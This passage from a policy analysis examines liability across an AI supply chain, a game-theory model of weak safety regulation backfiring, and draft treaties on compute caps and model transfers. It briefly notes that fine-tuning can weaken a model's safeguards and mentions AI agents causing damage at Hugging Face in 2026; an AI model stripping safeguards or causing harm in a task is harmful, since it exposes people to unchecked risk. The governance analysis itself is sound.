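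The knowledge test works least well for a private copy. A can agree to receive no information about how C uses M, and then truthfully say it did not know. Anthropic, for example, could not directly see how the US Defense Department used Claude Gov. Courts often ask instead what a company should have known, but they must then decide how hard A should have looked. The three-level proposal for attributing cyberattacks has a similar weakness when a state keeps its orders secret.

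### Why rules for one company can lower safety

The choice of test also affects how much each company spends on safety before anyone is harmed. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a law regulates one company in a chain and leaves out another. Their players are a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, which correspond to A and B. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the players move in this order:

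1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for A, for B or for both.
2. A chooses how much safety, *a*, to build into the model, or declines to take part.
3. B sees *a* and raises the model's safety to a final level *s*, or declines to take part. If either company declines, both earn nothing.
4. The product earns revenue of *r* × *s*. A receives a share *δ* of it and B receives the rest.

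Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount, so each further improvement costs more than the last. With *c*₁ and *c*₂ as the two companies' cost levels, their profits are:

- A's profit = *δrs* − *c*₁*a*²
- B's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₂(*s* − *a*)²

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Without regulation, B adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/2*c*₂ to the safety A supplied, because any more would cost more than it earns. A can predict this, and does best by building in *δr*/2*c*₁. If *r*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 and each company earns about 0.19.

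Now suppose a law requires B to bring the product's safety level to at least 0.40 and requires nothing of A. If A builds in no safety at all, B has to supply the whole 0.40 itself. B still makes a small profit, so it complies. A spends nothing and collects half the revenue, for a profit of 0.20. That is slightly more than A earned before, so A stops investing in safety. B now invests more in safety than it did without the law, but the product is a fifth less safe.

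The same formulas give the results of other rules.

| Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Safety A builds in | Final safety | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only weak rules have the perverse effect. In this example, a minimum for B alone lowers safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, A would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. At 0.50 or above, the law requires at least as much safety as the companies would have reached without it, so it cannot make the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some harmful range if both companies receive part of the revenue.

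A strict rule for B alone raises safety but leaves B with no profit. With a minimum of 1.00, A builds in just enough safety to keep B from giving up, so any unexpected cost would drive B out of the market. If the law also requires A to reach 0.50, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this by agreement without a legal requirement, because once A had spent the money, B would profit by doing less than it had promised.

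In the paper's example of backfiring, the companies bargain over the revenue after the regulator announces a minimum of 0.49 for B. A gets about 88% of the revenue, B's profit falls to zero, and safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49. A revised version from June 2025 fixes the shares in advance and lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In that version, Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire when they bind B or both companies, but never when they bind A alone.

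The result depends on several assumptions:

- Customers pay more for a safer product.
- Each company knows the other's costs and can predict its response.
- Everyone who stays in the market obeys the law.
- B can add safety but cannot remove it.
- A receives a share of what B earns.

The last two assumptions fit API access much better than open release. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and the revised paper leaves that possibility to later research. If A releases M for free, it receives no share of B's revenue. In the paper's analysis, A then invests nothing in safety whether or not the law regulates B, so regulating B cannot reduce A's investment. Real developers of open models do invest in safety, to protect their reputation or comply with the law, but the analysis does not include those motives.

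In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer explains that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes. Laufer compares a rule that covers only application companies to a food law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but gives large suppliers no duties. The suppliers could relax their own checks because they would expect the restaurants to find the bad ingredients.

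European law avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it imposes duties on A as well as regulating high-risk systems. BSA's division by role would avoid it too, if the developer's duties included safety work and not only paperwork. The danger is greatest when lawmakers take "responsibility follows use" to mean that only C and D have duties, and then require little of them.

### What the draft AI treaties leave out

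A treaty could settle which test applies between governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI and contains no duty aimed at general-purpose models. Two unofficial draft treaties would go much further.

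*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that governments ban AI systems above a compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop large training runs and monitor AI chips. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods.

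| Question | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; safeguards required above 10^21 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring and approval above 10^22 |
| What is training? | No definition | Any computation that optimises a model's parameters |
| What is deployment? | Banned above the limit, but no definition | Banned for superintelligence, but no definition |
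| Fine-tuning | Silent | Counts as training; banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Existing models | No exception; the ban covers possession and use | People may keep using them, but not modify them heavily |
| States outside the treaty | Silent | Restrictions on selling them chips; sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Transfer of a model | Banned above the limit, but no definition | No general rule |
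| Whose model is it after a transfer? | Silent | Silent, apart from an undefined reference to a "model owner" |

M took 150 times as much compute as either draft allows. Under Miotti's treaty, it would hardly matter whose model M is, because every government would be responsible for what happened under its own jurisdiction. The United States would have to stop A from possessing M, and France, Singapore and Germany would have to stop B, C and D from possessing or using it.

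This omission matters more for smaller models. Suppose A had trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and B had fine-tuned it with another 4 × 10^23. Each run is within the limit, but the total of 1.2 × 10^24 exceeds it. Miotti sets the limit by the compute needed to develop a system but doesn't specify whether B's total includes A's compute, so it is unclear whether France would have to ban B's version or only regulate it. The hospital would also need safeguards, because that duty applies to anyone who develops or uses a system above the lower threshold.

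Scher and colleagues define fine-tuning much more clearly. They chose not to ban the use of existing models because developers have already published the weights of many of them. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Governments could still prevent large alterations, which need many chips. If A had published M before the agreement began, A, C and D could keep running it, but B's fine-tuning would be 400 times over the limit. France would be in breach if it let B do it. B would be the violator even though it would probably not count as a provider under the European Commission's indicator.

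The limit applies to each run, and neither the definitions nor the article on training adds successive runs together. Several companies could therefore each fine-tune M with slightly less than 10^23 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse a suspicious series, but the draft has no rule for deciding whose model the result is.

This draft also assigns responsibility by place, because each government must stop oversized training by anyone within its jurisdiction. If B, a French company, rented machines in Norway, both governments might have to act. Scher and colleagues address this problem for banned research. In their notes, a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third, and each government is responsible for the part under its jurisdiction. The article on training has no equivalent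 explanation.

The restrictions on states outside the agreement focus on chips. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, although outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states. The notes suggest that members could also cut off outsiders' API access if necessary. MIRI's *Summary* says members would not have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others. These could include cyberattacks or military strikes on a project trying to build superintelligence.

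None of this settles what happens if a company outside the agreement trains a model above the limit and publishes it. If C, in a member state, hosted the file, it would not be training anything. The ban on deploying superintelligence would stop C if the model were powerful enough, but the draft does not define "deploy" or assign the model to anyone. The only hint is in the article on testing, which bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the "model owner" agrees. The article does not identify the owner of a model that A trained, B altered and C runs.

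The omission follows from the agreement's purpose, which is to prevent dangerous models from being created. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such a model exists, governments would need more invasive controls on its use. In 2025 they judged that running existing models posed little risk of advancing superintelligence. But a model can do other kinds of damage without further training, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in 2026, and a treaty covering such damage would have to specify who is responsible for the model.

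*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) deals more directly with transfers. In one of its proposals, allied governments and companies would train a model together and then either sell API access or send the weights to a licensed organisation in each participating country. Inspectors would check that the licensed organisations did not copy the model, pass it on or fine-tune it in dangerous ways, much as they check that nuclear power plants do not divert fuel. Like the aviation rule on leases, this arrangement would work for a private copy of M, because C could hold the licence and answer for breaking it, but not for weights that A had already published.
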